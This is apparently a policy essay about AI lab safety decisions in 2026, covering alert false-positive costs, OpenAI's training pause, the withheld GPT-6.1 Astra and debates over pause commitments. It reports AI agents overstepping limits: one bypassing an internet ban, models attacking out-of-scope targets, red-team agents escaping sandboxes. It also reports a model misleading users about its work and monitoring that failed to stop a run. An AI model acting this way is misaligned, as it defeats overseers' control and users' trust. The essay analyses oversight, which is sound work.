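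| False pages for each real one | Hours lost to false alarms | Loss a real stop must avert to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | $1.5 million |
| 19 | 57 | $6 million |
| 499 | 1,497 | $150 million |

Spending $6 million to prevent an attack on another company looks worthwhile, since the attack on Hugging Face brought OpenAI a subpoena and weeks of disrupted research. It is not worthwhile if the one real alert a month concerns an agent that read a harmless public web page, or if the pause comes too late. Even when everybody meets the targets, an hour can pass between the first flag and the pause, which is too long to stop an agent that needs ten minutes to do its damage.

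Staff can reduce the lost time by clearing false pages quickly. If they cleared 12 of the 19 within half an hour, the company would lose only 21 hours. But people who clear pages all month get used to it and may clear the real one too. With 499 false pages for each real one, hardly anybody would still read them carefully.

### The training pause of September 2026

On 20 September an OpenAI agent working on a search task got around the company's ban on internet access and asked a public chatbot questions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports, citing OpenAI, that the run did not stop automatically as expected, that this caused confusion about whether it should have, and that someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

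That is five times the 30 minutes in the August rules. The monitoring raised an alert and a person read it, but the default failed. People who expect a machine to stop a run have a reason not to stop it themselves, much as bystanders leave an emergency to one another. OpenAI could probably have found the problem earlier by staging a false alarm and timing the response.

The agent did little harm, and OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. The company still abandoned training of that model, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and retested its defences.

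OpenAI took such a large step because the incident had undermined its safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The agent had just disproved the first assumption. Writing down such assumptions gives a company triggers it might not otherwise have thought of, because each is a specific claim that an incident can disprove. Written assumptions would also have helped in June, when on-call staff had to judge for themselves whether strange behaviour mattered.

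OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September. It was the second in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but outsiders can't check a company's confidence. The other condition, that OpenAI had confirmed the repair and tested its defences again, was much better because an independent assessor could verify it.

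Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how, before resuming, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. In some cases they succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then repaired. OpenAI also improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down.

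The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's production safeguards. OpenAI told them it had patched these weaknesses, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not verified the fixes. The decision to restart therefore rested mostly on OpenAI's own judgement. This restart was still more careful than the one just before the attack on Hugging Face.

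### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company treats this as a separate case, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. In internal tests, OpenAI's researchers found that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without checking with the user, and used outside services when that could be risky.

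Some of the findings were favorable. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, and Digital Trends reported that it also wrote better. Executives who wanted to launch could have presented it as an improvement with a few side effects. But Jain told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on honest communication with users.

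OpenAI could compare GPT-6.1 Astra with earlier models. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the model did poorly on tests of how well it followed instructions and was more deceptive than its predecessors. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had advertised that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. A new version that lost some of that improvement would have been awkward to defend.

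Neither CBS News nor Engadget gives a figure for the bar, so it is hard to tell where it was. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that month, although Britain's AI Security Institute had found that it sometimes attacked simulated targets that testers had told it were out of bounds. In some runs the model reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and then went ahead, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute tested the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards, so the decisions to release GPT-6 Astra and withhold GPT-6.1 Astra may well be consistent. But nobody outside the company could have predicted both decisions from the published results.

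OpenAI also gave up fairly little by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna during September, so its customers already had three new models. The company also plans to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, so it keeps much of what it had paid for.

OpenAI was also under close scrutiny. A Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue AI agents that week. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) lists other embarrassments from the period, including a breach of an Australian health statistics site and 53 leaked images from ChatGPT users. If GPT-6.1 Astra had deceived a customer in October, few people would have accepted that the company could not have known.

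### What differed from the warnings that failed

The table compares these two decisions with the e-mails about monitoring that OpenAI's executives received before the attack on Hugging Face.

| | E-mails about monitoring | GPT-6.1 Astra | September training pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated bar | None reported | A release standard, with no published figure | Written assumptions in a safety case |
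| Measured results | None reported | Tests against earlier models | Records of one agent's actions |
| Public scrutiny | Low | High | High |
| Cost of acting | Delayed launches | Modest | High |
| Decision | Tests went ahead | No release | An 11-day pause |

The e-mails and GPT-6.1 Astra differ on all four factors, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, and this pair covers only two. There may also be a fifth factor, because by September OpenAI's executives had seen one of their own models attack another company, and that alone could have made them listen.

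The training pause was expensive, which shows that a warning can lead to action even when the cost is high. But it happened in the same week and under the same scrutiny, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have paused otherwise. The most useful case would be a warning with a stated threshold and measured results that arrived in a year when few outsiders were watching, though for that reason outsiders would seldom hear of it.

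Some people doubt that safety was the real reason for such pauses. When OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August, the Chinese business outlet Yicai quoted commenters who thought a safety pause could become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. They pointed out that outsiders can't tell the two apart. Yicai also reported that OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18% in a quarter but its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion, which disappointed some investors.

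Commercial pressure like this gives a company a motive to make excuses, but it also makes a pause more expensive. Anthropic had paused some training too, and Fortune (2026) observed that both companies were preparing to sell shares and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. That competition is probably healthy as long as outsiders can check the claims. A company that publishes its test and threshold beforehand can't easily invent or hide a safety problem later.

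### Committing in advance

The argument for committing in advance is that people judge a threshold more fairly before they know which launch it will stop. Stelling and colleagues describe the ideal commitment as an if-then rule: if a measure of risk reaches one threshold, a measure of safeguards must reach another, and if the company can't meet the second threshold, it should pause development or release. Such a rule also spares an employee from having to persuade executives that the danger justifies a delay, and makes it easier to notice when the company backs out.

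OpenAI's conduct in August is decent evidence that such rules can work. After several days of tests on Astra, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then tightened its security requirements without needing proof that Astra was dangerous, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. Fortune (2026) called the two-week training pause the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. However, the attack on Hugging Face was also a reason for the pause, so the threshold doesn't fully explain it. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September.

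The main objection to triggers is that whoever writes one can rewrite it. Eleven days after the announcement about Astra, OpenAI said it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the reason was that its models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI wants the rules to cover training as well as release, which is a good reason to revise them, since the model mainly responsible for the July attack was never meant for release. But a company has the strongest motive to loosen a threshold when its models reach it.

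Never changing the rules would also be a mistake, because a rule based on a guess made in 2023 may stop harmless work or miss a danger nobody foresaw. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that companies expect to update their policies as they learn more. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell which changes were legitimate when companies published no record of them.

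### Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's safety framework once contained one of the clearest promises to stop, a commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in a February 2026 update (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

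Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also wrote that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals instead. Time reported that the company would still delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

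Chris Painter of METR told Time that the change suggested Anthropic was moving into triage, because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. Painter also worried that without sharp thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. This criticism is serious because an employee who could once have argued that a model had crossed a threshold now has to argue that an overall judgement in a long report is wrong.

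The argument from competition is partly right, since a pause averts less harm if a rival will cause the same harm anyway. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made its promise in 2023, and a commitment to pause whatever others do means little if the company drops it because others haven't paused. The point about unclear tests is even weaker, because a company can treat an unclear result as positive. OpenAI did this with Astra, as Anthropic had in May 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards without having established that the model needed them.

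Anthropic's openness has some merit, however. A promise that executives privately don't intend to keep is worse than no promise, because employees and governments rely on it. It also tempts the company to decide that each new model falls just short of the threshold. A company can evidently pause work without having promised to, at least when its mistakes are in the news. Anthropic paused some of its work in the summer after its models took unauthorised actions, although it soon resumed most of that work under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

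Companies could make their triggers harder to rewrite. They might delay any looser threshold by six months, so that it can't be used to clear the model that prompted it, or require the consent of a body with no stake in the launch, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. California's SB 53 provides a mild check by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In a much stronger proposal, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and according to Engadget he invited Sam Altman to join the request. A company can't rewrite a court order, but a judge may be slow to correct a badly drafted one.

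### The threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected. On 10 November 2026, the company said in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress was already about twice as fast as before.

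It is sensible to count an expected speed-up as well as an observed one, because evidence about a fast-moving risk arrives late. METR's study took about 11 weeks. If progress has doubled in speed, those 11 weeks bring as much progress as 22 weeks used to, and a company that waits to observe the speed-up may be well past the threshold when the results come in.

But nobody can test what Anthropic's leaders expect of a model they haven't trained, whereas an assessor with access to the data can test a claim about current models. The leaders could announce an expectation early out of caution, or delay the announcement for as long as it would be inconvenient. The wording also let Anthropic accept that it had met the threshold without withdrawing its August statement that the speed-up so far was less than twofold.

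Anthropic made the statement in a prospectus, which lends it some weight because a company that misleads investors there can face lawsuits. But investors may be pleased to read that a company expects its research to accelerate, so the admission was less damaging than most unwelcome findings. It also had a weaker consequence than it might once have had, because after the February revision, meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige anyone to stop training. Under the old approach, Anthropic would have had to pause if it met a threshold without the safeguards for it.
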